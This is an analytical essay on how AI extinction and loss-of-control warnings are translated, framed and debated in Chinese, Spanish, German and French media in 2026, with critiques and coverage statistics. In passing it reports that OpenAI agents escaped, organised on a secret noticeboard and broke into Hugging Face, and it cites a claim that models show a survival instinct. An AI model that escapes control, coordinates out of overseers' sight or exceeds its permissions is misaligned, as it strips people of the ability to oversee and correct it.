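On one reading, official writers have adopted the concept of existential risk along with some of its vocabulary. The best evidence is that Qing Yuan connected the threat to humanity with the possibility that AI might improve rapidly and develop goals nobody intended. An author who only wanted a frightening phrase could have left out that explanation. Hu's tests also suggest that a state institute treats models exceeding their authority as a practical problem. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) reported in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that some influential members of China's AI policy community had privately expressed growing concern about frontier risks, and that some of them were interested in slowing development as one response.

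Another reading is that the words serve aims the Party already had. "Controllable" was in the 2017 plan, and a government that wants control over information, companies and the internet has reasons to want controllable AI even if it never considers extinction. Zhang Xin's Huanqiu opinion piece *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* puts "technology getting out of control" last in a list of risks that could disturb social order and even threaten national security. The possible harms in that passage are to the economy, the state and the international order.

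Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has similar priorities. In April, Trivium China (2026) summarised an article he wrote for *Qiushi* that placed the technological contest between great powers beside subversion, separatism and terrorism, and discussed AI's use in war. In September he listed six principal risks from AI, including one to the security of China's political regime, as Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Catherine Thorbecke argued in her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing worried less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart. In France, Puel (2026) also tied China's AI race to the need to preserve Party control in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*.

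Diplomacy explains some of the timing. On 12 September Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI, but also for tighter controls on chip exports to China so that American companies would keep their lead. China's foreign ministry called his essay "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War script". Two months later *Qiushi* printed a warning about human survival that Amodei could have agreed with. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that most of the official criticism had been about Amodei's treatment of China and hardly addressed his call for slower development, so the criticism and the *Qiushi* warning are less contradictory than they look. But the contrast suggests that warnings about the same danger are more acceptable in official media when they support cooperation through the UN than when they support American export controls.

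Academic writing on diplomacy also fits this reading. Liu and Xu (2025), in *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践*, present Chinese policy on AI safety as an application of the Global Security Initiative, Xi's general programme for international security, which could cover many other dangers as well.

The two readings are compatible, because a government can believe that AI might escape human control and still use the danger to argue for institutions that it hosts. Qing Yuan's essay includes the steps of the argument, so it is good evidence that the concept has reached the Party's most authoritative journal, but it shows little about how much the leadership worries. Disaster relief is a strange place to begin cooperation if one expects a threat to human survival soon, although Qing Yuan's reason was that governments trust each other too little to begin with anything harder. Qing Yuan also did not ask Chinese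 companies to slow down or to delay a model that failed a test.

Such a demand would be better evidence than another strongly worded sentence, because it would cost somebody money. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers described. This preparation is also better evidence than vocabulary, but safety rules can serve several purposes at once, as when a test that stops a model from acting without permission protects humanity, a bank and the Party.

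Agreement at conferences is even weaker evidence. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an article from Tsinghua, Dong (2025) described scientists and officials from China, the United States and Europe nodding gravely when Hinton spoke in Shanghai about machines replacing people. Dong thought the apparent consensus hid a paradox in how the world governs AI.

### Translating China's words back into English

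Few foreign officials can read *Qiushi* in Chinese, so most rely on translations from newsletters, think tanks, English-language Chinese state media and, increasingly, software. The wording of these translations determines how closely the Chinese text seems to resemble the English debate that supplied many of its ideas.

The clearest example is Qing Yuan's use of 智能爆发. The usual Chinese for "intelligence explosion", a term coined by the British mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, is 智能爆炸, which uses the word for a bomb going off. Yu (2026) used the usual term in August in *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究*, a column for the Chinese portal Sina, next to a translation of both halves of Bostrom's definition. Qing Yuan's word, 爆发, can also describe a volcano erupting, a war breaking out or sales taking off, and according to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers took 智能爆发 as a looser "intelligence burst". "Explosion"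 is probably the right translation, since Qing Yuan connected 智能爆发 with AI developing unintended goals, but it makes the borrowing from English-language theory look more certain than the Chinese does.

A translator who makes several such choices in the same direction can change the tone of the whole sentence. All the versions below are defensible.

| Chinese | Stronger English | Milder English |
|---|---|---|
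| 更令人警惕的是 | "still more alarming" | "something that calls for even more vigilance" |
| 脱离人类约束 | "breaking free of human control" | "going beyond human constraints" |
| 智能爆发 | "an intelligence explosion" | "a surge in intelligence" |
| 与人类预期不一致的目标 | "misaligned goals" | "goals that differ from what people expect" |
| 重大安全风险 | "a grave security threat" | "major safety risks" |

The stronger column reads like a paper from an American AI safety group and the milder one reads like a product warning, but both refer to human survival.

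Translators of 安全 must choose between "safety" and "security". The standards committee chose "safety" for the official English title of its framework, although it is a cybersecurity committee and the text covers both. The choice makes the document look like a counterpart to Western work on AI safety. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* also chose "safety" when it translated a passage from Xi's July speech. In that passage, Xi wanted to reinforce the 安全底线, which ChinaTalk called the "safety baseline", and to keep AI "always" under human control. 底线 is a line that nobody may fall below, and Chinese officials often translate it as "bottom line". "Baseline" sounds more like a technical standard. Qing Yuan repeated Xi's passage almost word for word without quotation marks, so someone reading the essay only in English could easily mistake Xi's words for Qing Yuan's.

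The headline of the People's Daily interview with Xue was about AI's challenge to 人主体性, a harder term to translate. Pekingnology chose "human agency", which suggests people's ability to make their own decisions. Philosophers often translate 主体性 as "subjectivity", but American readers can more easily connect "agency" with loss of control, whether or not Xue had that in mind.

Chinese institutions also write in English for foreign readers. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong proposed technical safety standards as "the lowest common denominator among states" in *Governing AI before it governs us* (China Daily, 2026). In September the same newspaper criticised Americans for seeing competition in AI as an "existential, winner-take-all contest". Here "existential" refers to the danger of losing a race between countries, but a search of the newspaper for the word would also return articles about extinction.

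On 26 September, China's foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance" to "super intelligence", Washington's new name for AI, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Diplomats use this phrase, a stock translation of 重视, about almost any subject, so it doesn't mean that China has adopted the name or has a view on superintelligence.

American policy may depend partly on such details of translation. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) described a common argument that the United States can't slow down because China won't. He also wrote that several experts had long insisted that China's government and laboratories were not "AGI-pilled", meaning they did not take the prospect of human-level AI seriously. An English reader will probably doubt that claim after learning that *Qiushi* has warned of an "intelligence explosion",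 but may not if the phrase is translated as a "surge in intelligence".

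## Whether the idea is taken up or reported as foreign

Unlike *Qiushi*, newspapers outside China rarely have a diplomatic use for warnings about AI. An editor in Mendoza or Leipzig who receives a story about human extinction has to decide whether it concerns the paper's readers or only people in San Francisco.

### Three outcomes

A newspaper adopts the idea when it treats extinction or loss of control as a problem that its own readers and government share. Irma Argüello, founder of a nuclear security foundation in Buenos Aires, came close to this in *Inteligencia artificial* (2026), published in the Argentine newspaper Perfil a week after Coxon resigned. She wrote that all the alarms go off when developers themselves give the warning, and asked what they see that ordinary users don't. She used *modelos de frontera* as if her readers knew the term, but quoted Amodei's verb "pace" in English.

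A writer can also adapt the idea by tying it to something the country already worries about, such as jobs, rights or dependence on American companies. Diéguez (2026) did this in *Contener a Silicon Valley y otros empeños difíciles* (Containing Silicon Valley and other difficult undertakings), an essay for Letras Libres, a magazine with Mexican and Spanish editions. Suleyman wrote about containing a machine, but Diéguez, a Spanish philosopher of science, wants to contain the companies because he thinks the real danger is the elite that controls AI. The illustration's web address dates from August, so he had probably finished the essay before Coxon resigned.

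In the third outcome, extinction remains an American quarrel that readers watch from outside. Two days after the resignation, the French site Journal du Geek published Olivier (2026), whose headline begins *« L'IA pourrait tous nous tuer »* ("AI could kill us all") and continues *malaise chez Anthropic* (unease at Anthropic). The headline presents the possible death of everyone as a personnel matter at one firm. The summary gives Hubinger's 10% as the chance that AI *menace l'existence humaine* (threatens human existence), which is also milder than killing all humans.

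Five signs help to tell the outcomes apart, but each can mislead.

| Sign | What it suggests | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the warning | the writer does not vouch for it | reporters put them around any quotation |
| Attribution in every sentence | the belief belongs to somebody else | careful reporters attribute every disputed claim |
| A gloss beside a term | the idea is new to readers | specialist sites skip glosses even in foreign stories |
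| A local speaker | the country has a part in the debate | the speaker may be there to dismiss the danger |
| A named local consequence | the story is about the readers | a paragraph on jobs fits almost any story about AI |

Quotation marks are probably the weakest sign. *Un pari sur nos vies* (2026), Euronews's French report on Coxon, has him warning of a 'catastrophe' in its headline, in quotation marks. The German version, *Spiel mit unserem Leben* (2026), has him warning of a *KI-Katastrophe* without them. The French looks more sceptical, but the two pages went online 20 seconds apart, so software may well have produced both, as with Euronews's later guide to doomers and boosters. If so, nobody at Euronews decided to make the French version sound sceptical.

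### A Chinese report and a Spanish blog post

On 14 September the Chinese portal 凤凰网 published Yu Lei's report *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) ("AI companies keep warning of human doomsday. Is it real worry or another way of showing off?"). The report summarises a discussion among editors at TechCrunch, an American technology site.

| Paragraph | Content | Whose view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the industry is having its fiercest argument yet about human survival, as Anthropic prepares to sell shares | TechCrunch |
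| 2 | companies are "gambling with our lives"; the risk is above 10% in the next decade | Coxon; Hubinger, unnamed |
| 3 | the 10% is a subjective guess, but Coxon paid for his view with his job | Anthony Ha |
| 4–5 | even sincere warnings can work as a "display of ability" | Kirsten Korosec |
| 6 | Anthropic may file its share prospectus within weeks | TechCrunch |
| 7 | its lawyers may have to list the end of humanity as a business risk (a joke) | Sean O'Kane |
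| 8 | investors may pay more for a more dangerous model | Korosec |
| 9 | the recent incidents look like poor control, not polished publicity | O'Kane |
| 10–11 | companies seem less sure of their models; talk of extinction hides jobs, energy use and climate | Ha |
| 12 | the warnings mix real worry, weak control and a signal to investors | Yu |

Yu cites an American source or Coxon in each of the first eleven paragraphs and gives a personal view only in the last. Four phrases are in quotation marks, including "gambling with our lives" and "above 10%". The report includes no Chinese speaker, company or regulator. The harms to jobs and the climate are general, and the people with the most at stake at the end are investors in an American company.

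Those signs suggest that Yu reported the story as foreign. But Yu did not explain 对齐 (alignment), superintelligence or what Hugging Face is, so the portal's technology readers were evidently familiar with the vocabulary. A country's press can adopt the vocabulary and still report the dispute as foreign.

Two days later, Alvy (2026) took almost the opposite approach in *Va a ser el fin del mundo por culpa de la IA*, on the Spanish technology blog Microsiervos. According to the headline, AI is going to end the world *a menos que hagamos algo* (unless we do something), and almost everyone in charge of the world's AI agrees. That "we" includes readers in Spain. The summary adds a joke that if the end does come, we will at least go with more style than the silly dinosaurs.

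Alvy opens by complaining that journalists, pundits and podcasters have talked nonstop about the end of the world. He starts to give his own "always qualified opinion", then admits he is joking and promises statements from people who really know the subject. The first nine people he cites are Coxon, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk, Huang, Jack Clark of Anthropic, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and Bill Gates. None of them is Spanish or mentions any consequence for Spain.

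The statements look like quotations, but Alvy warns in brackets that they are not literal. He puts the speaker's name above each one and leaves out "he said", so Altman's reads as a plain claim that AI could escape human control and that development should stop if nobody can guarantee its safety. Coxon's statement does not contain the word "alignment". According to it, nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced systems *obedezcan las intenciones humanas* (obey human intentions). This wording combines two of the usual glosses.

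Alvy distances himself from the claim of danger through jokes, which none of the five signs would catch. Software that counted quotation marks and speech verbs would rate his post as a stronger endorsement of that claim than Yu's report, but a human reader might disagree. Because one text is a news report and the other a blog post, comparing them also reveals little about China and Spain.

### Warnings as advertising

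Writers who report the idea without adopting it usually give a reason, and in September 2026 the most common seems to have been that the warnings help sell the product. Muro (2026), in *¿Todos vamos a morir en manos de la IA?*, a newsletter for the Argentine site Cenital, wrote that whoever warns about these companies destroying humanity also promotes their abilities, and that nobody then questions their technological power or what the stock market expects of them. In France, Jordan Servan made the same connection in Begeek's *Le risque d’une IA hors de contrôle inquiète Anthropic* (2026), remarking that it took some nerve to talk about the end of humanity a few weeks before a possible share sale.

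German journalists returned to the question for weeks. In *Warum warnen ausgerechnet KI-Konzerne vor der Apokalypse?*, published on the news site n-tv, Stoppel (2026) asked why AI companies, of all people, were warning of the apocalypse. The line above his headline uses the English term "Doom Trolling", in quotation marks, for this phenomenon. Two days later, on the same site, Lohner (2026) argued in *KI-Horrorwarnungen sind die ideale Werbung für Techriesen* that the horror warnings are ideal advertising for tech giants, regardless of which risk is real.

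Lohner's point limits what the argument can prove, because if a warning would attract investors whether or not it were true, attracting them is no evidence that it is false. In Yu's report, Korosec thought many of the researchers and executives were probably worried, and that their fear suited the business anyway. Someone can accept all of this and still think Hubinger's estimate is about right.

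The critics also disagree about what the companies gain from the warnings. Halm (2026), in *Die Bullshit-Apokalypse*, an article in a German trade publication, compared the AI bosses to poker players with nothing in their hands who are trying to bluff their way out of their obligations. On that view the warnings hide a weak product, whereas Muro thinks they show off a strong one. Diéguez believes that the elite stirs up fear so that governments will leave it alone, while the unnamed critics in the BBC's explainer suspected that the companies wanted regulation, to keep competitors out. Diéguez's explanation fits the public record badly, because Amodei has called for compulsory audits and Hassabis for tests that would become compulsory, according to Alvy's summaries, although a company can ask for rules in public and lobby against them in private.

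The usual reply to the advertising argument is that some people have issued warnings that harmed their own interests. In *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, the American essayist Solnit (2026) quotes Coxon's announcement at length, including the sentence "This is not a marketing stunt." Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but tell him privately that they are afraid. If he is right, the public warnings understate what insiders believe, although outsiders cannot check these private conversations. Solnit noted that some people still called his resignation a publicity stunt, which she attributed to the public's deep distrust of the industry.

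Coxon also gave up shares in Anthropic two months before he would have received them in full, according to an essay that the Chinese business site Huxiu published in translation. Alvy says Coxon spent two months at the company. Neither source gives a value for the shares, so it is hard to judge how much he lost. But Coxon's case answers the critics better than Hubinger's, since Hubinger still works for Anthropic and could gain from a successful share sale.

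People who never worked for these companies make an even stronger case. In *Panikmache oder echte Gefahr?* (2026), the German IT security specialist Dennis-Kenji Kipker judged Amodei's warning to be justified. Halm mentions another outsider, Alan Turing, who expected machines to take control at some stage. Halm dates the remark to the 1940s, but Turing made it in 1951, when he worked at the University of Manchester. Even if these people are wrong, their warnings show that advertising can't explain the whole idea, even if it explains why some executives repeat it so readily.

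In *¿Va a matarnos a todos la inteligencia artificial?*, a Spanish newsletter, Sacristán (2026) combined suspicion with alarm. He began with the exaggerated promises and threats that AI companies use to attract investors, then turned to OpenAI's escaped agents. By his account, 1,200 of them set up a secret noticeboard, exchanged thousands of messages and organised themselves with leaders, volunteers and martyrs. He thought this was a much more tangible threat. O'Kane had reached a similar view at TechCrunch, arguing that a company seeking publicity would hardly choose to look unable to manage its own software.

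### Warnings as Silicon Valley ideology

Other critics accept that the warnings are sincere but object to the beliefs behind them, such as longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now because so many people may live then. Longtermists therefore treat even a small risk of extinction as more important than almost any present harm. Bostrom's 2002 definition, which includes the loss of humanity's potential, already contains much of this reasoning.

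In 2023 Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped longtermism with six other beliefs under the name TESCREAL. *P(doom)*, an opinion piece in Imperial College London's student newspaper (Mathur, 2026), lists the seven as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres and Gebru argue that these movements share members and assumptions, and that the same hopes for a transformed humanity inspire both the race to build superintelligence and the fear of it. Torres had earlier written from within the field, publishing an introduction to existential risks in 2017.

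The acronym TESCREAL is hard to translate. In Spanish, effective altruism is *altruismo eficaz*, which reverses the initials, and German spells cosmism with a K. *Racionalismo* makes Spanish readers think of Descartes, but Torres and Gebru mean the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing and the website LessWrong.

Chinese has the same difficulty with 理性主义, the usual word for Descartes's rationalism. Huxiu's *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026), a translation of Ian Duncan's essay "Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse", reduces the confusion by referring to a rationalist subculture. Duncan traces the subculture back 25 years and describes a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, where almost 500 people listened to readings about possible human extinction, accompanied by a live band and a choir of 28. The translation changes the date in Coxon's warning that AI might kill everyone from "by the end of the decade"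 to the end of the century, 70 years later.

The essay's most useful criticism is about who assesses AI systems. According to Huxiu's summary, the assessors and the people they assess belong to one circle of 40 or 50 close acquaintances, with no rules on conflicts of interest. The proposed remedies are compulsory declarations of interests, independent repetition of tests and outside supervision. An Argentine or German government could ask for these without first deciding whether Coxon is right about the danger.

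Maréchal's broader attack, *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI* (2026), appeared in the American publication Tech Policy Press. It describes the superintelligence that the industry promises as a class of "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings". Some enthusiasts may talk like that, but Suleyman's definition requires only that a machine outperform people at all tasks, and Russell's fears don't depend on a machine being conscious.

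The reply to the ideology argument is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. The label also fits some of the idea's supporters badly. Wiener worried about the purposes of machines in 1960, before most of these movements existed, and nobody would call the *Qiushi* essay longtermist. The ideology argument does explain why the English vocabulary took the form it did and why its leading users know one another.

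Calling the idea American is also less of a local judgement than it appears. Three days before Muro's newsletter, the Buenos Aires daily La Nación ran Goldberg's *Por qué los oligarcas tecnológicos están dispuestos a arriesgar el apocalipsis* (2026) in its world news section. Michelle Goldberg is an American columnist, so Argentines could read an American's criticism of the faith of American technology magnates in translation. In English, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) had made the advertising argument a day before Muro did, and Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, told readers of the British magazine Prospect that the industry itself had imposed the story of extinction. Muro and Lohner may have reached their views independently, since the suspicion is obvious. But a newspaper that runs a sceptical column may have imported the other side of the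 English-language debate rather than resisted the debate.

### Warnings as a distraction

Espino (2026), in *El discurso de la IA*, called the AI bosses *mercaderes del apocalipsis* (merchants of the apocalypse). Writing for Letras Libres on 24 September, he argued that Musk, Amodei and Altman want to be prophets of AI's future to avoid answering for what their companies do now. He accepted that people should listen to them, but not blindly. Servan at Begeek, Richard Seymour in Jacobin and Ha at TechCrunch also thought that talk of extinction distracts from damage already under way.

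The argument about present harms is the easiest of the three to turn into an adapted story, because those harms can be local. A Chilean reporter can visit a data centre that uses scarce water, and a Spanish union can count lost translation jobs. Espino complains, in part, that the prophets make such reporting look petty.

The argument also implies that people who hear about extinction will worry less about bias or unemployment. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. They published the results in April 2025 as *Existential Risk Narratives About Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about AI's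 benefits. The researchers then compared how worried the groups were about each kind of risk.

The headlines about catastrophe raised people's fear of it but did not lower their concern about present harms, which stayed well above their concern about extinction. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that the public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

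The experiments address the claim about readers' minds but not the other claims. Espino wrote about what executives have to answer for, and Seymour's standfirst is about investment as well as attention. Ministers have limited time and newspapers have limited space, so extinction could displace other subjects there even if readers can worry about both. The participants also saw only a few headlines in a survey, which is very different from three weeks of coverage. They all lived in countries where the warnings are in the national language and many of the companies are domestic. Someone in Bogotá might react differently to a danger that foreigners both create and announce, but nobody seems to have run the experiment there.

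### Two counts of English-language news

Two large counts of AI news show how much coverage extinction received before September 2026. The same team made both counts, which cover January 2022 to October 2024, so they are not independent.

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) searched GDELT, a database of world news, for 41 English keywords. They kept only national news outlets with a known political leaning and downloaded 42,853 articles from 27 countries, losing most of the rest to paywalls and dead links. They then used GPT-4o to pick out the 16,312 articles that described negative effects of AI and sort those effects into types.

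Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of those 16,312 articles, or about 1,180. Of the six types of risk reported, only environmental risks were less common, at 1.86%. Societal risks, mainly lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. Extinction and loss of control came up in fewer than 3% of all 42,853 articles.

The share of existential risks varied a little by region, and was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and lowest in Africa. Outlets on the political right mentioned these risks in 9.1% of articles and those on the left in 6.8%. When the researchers checked GPT-4o's sorting against their own labels, about 15% of its choices were plainly wrong, and they kept only types for which it had found at least 70% of the cases they had found themselves. Given these errors, a difference of two percentage points may mean little.

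These figures are some evidence against the distraction argument. Newspapers wrote about jobs, deception and rights far more often than about extinction throughout 2023, even with that year's two open letters and the Bletchley summit. But the count can't show what newspapers would have printed if nobody had mentioned extinction.

The smaller count, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), compares six countries. It draws on 31,252 articles, of which 12,385 described negative effects, and almost two thirds of those came from the United States. The table gives the share of each country's articles that mention each of three kinds of risk.

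| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| Britain | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

If newspapers adapted the idea to local concerns, their coverage would differ in ways like these. South Africa is one of the world's most unequal countries, and its newspapers wrote most about inequality and economic harm. The researchers suggest that the legacy of apartheid may also explain the attention to discrimination, but they did not test this.

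The researchers did not count extinction separately, because their classification puts it under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", together with chatbot errors. That category reached 21.4% in Israel and 20.0% in the United States. Within it, American outlets on the left wrote mostly about unreliable software, while those on the right wrote mostly about mass harm or the end of humanity. Two newspapers could therefore have the same percentage while covering different subjects.

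### What English-language counts leave out

Both studies used English text. For the six countries, the researchers explained that they preferred articles they could read and check themselves. This is sensible for measuring which risks English-language newspapers cover. But an English-language newspaper in Delhi or Tel Aviv can copy "existential risk" straight from an American report, while a Hindi or Hebrew one has to find words for it. The counts leave out every article whose writer had to decide how to express the term in another language.

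They also leave out most readers in many of the 27 countries. Europe's 9.0% comes from outlets that publish in English, probably mainly British ones, so it doesn't measure how often a Polish or Portuguese newspaper mentions extinction. An English-language newspaper outside the English-speaking countries often writes for diplomats, businesspeople and foreign residents, who may follow American technology more closely than their neighbours do.

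A list of translated keywords would miss paraphrases, so searching in more languages would not be enough. Allaham and colleagues' method could avoid this problem, because it used GPT-4o to sort summaries of what an article described rather than search for fixed terms. Researchers could run it on articles in Spanish or Arabic, then record separately whether the journalist used a loanword, a calque or a paraphrase. They would have to check the model's accuracy again in each language.

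One study, *Reframing Datafication* (Paganoni and Becerra, 2026), compares 836 English articles from 12 outlets in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States with 826 Spanish articles from nine outlets in Argentina, Chile, Mexico and Spain. Nearly all date from between late 2019 and July 2024. A program grouped words that tend to occur together into 20 topics per language, and the researchers read typical articles and combined the topics into six broad narratives.

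The narrative that Paganoni and Becerra call "AI versus human", which includes fears of extinction, was about equally prominent in the English and Spanish articles. Jobs and education were more prominent in Spanish. Corporate investment and competition were central in English and had no direct counterpart in Spanish. Only the English articles had a distinct topic on rivalry between the United States and China. Paganoni and Becerra connect such differences to local labour markets and to the largest technology companies having their headquarters outside the Spanish-speaking world.

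This fits the idea that newspapers in Spanish adapt AI stories to their readers' concerns. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because "AI versus human" also covers articles on whether a computer can be creative or have a sense of humour. The Spanish articles could contain half as many warnings of extinction as the English ones and still have the same total if they contained more comparisons with the human brain.

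### Whether September 2026 changed the pattern

No published count covers September 2026, so it is not yet known whether extinction took a larger share of AI coverage or only rose along with the rest. Coxon's announcement certainly drew a lot of attention. Muro estimated that it had more than 150 million views and began his newsletter by saying that half the planet was talking about the same thing.

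Commentary from that month and the next suggests a more limited change. After the first agency reports, writers in several countries made their own arguments, and the subject reached publications that don't specialise in technology. In *Anuncian el apocalipsis por culpa de la Inteligencia Artificial*, Barros asked readers of Los Andes, a regional newspaper in western Argentina, whether the danger was real or the alarm exaggerated. *El diablo en el algoritmo* (2026), on the Spanish site El Español, relied on an authority closer to home than Hubinger, citing Isaac Marcet's essay *Espiral* for the claim that AI models now behave like parasites with an uncontrollable survival instinct. The summary presents this without quotation marks, as something Marcet has documented, and goes well beyond what Coxon or Hubinger had claimed about current systems.

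Other writers took a position between alarm and dismissal. In *Claude, ¿vas a matarnos a todos?*, another piece for Letras Libres, Fonseca (2026) argues that the problem is people's complete ignorance of AI, rather than AI itself or the prophets.

Yet most of this commentary was about the same few Americans. Muro, Espino, Halm and Lohner asked what Altman and Amodei were trying to achieve. On 25 October, Knuchel (2026) asked the same question in *Warum verbreiten Tech-CEOs die KI-Weltuntergangsszenarien?* and offered readers of the Swiss site Watson six theories. None of the five named a ministry, law or company of their own country in a headline or summary. They had taken up the debate about the warnings, but few writers besides Argüello asked what their own government should do if the warnings were true.

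A handful of articles can't establish that this was typical. These are also opinion pieces, which are the most likely to discuss motives, because questioning why people are issuing a warning gives the writer a good angle. A reporter covering a parliamentary question in Madrid or Berne about superintelligence would have written a very different article.

Researchers would need monthly figures to tell whether Coxon's resignation changed the coverage. The English-language counts stop in October 2024, and in the 23 months before he resigned, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, hundreds of millions of people started using AI and several governments held summits. A comparison of 2024 with September 2026 couldn't separate the effect of his resignation from the effects of these other events. A monthly series for a few newspapers in each language, with the agency copies removed, could show whether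 local speakers and local consequences became more common after 8 September, and whether any increase lasted into November.
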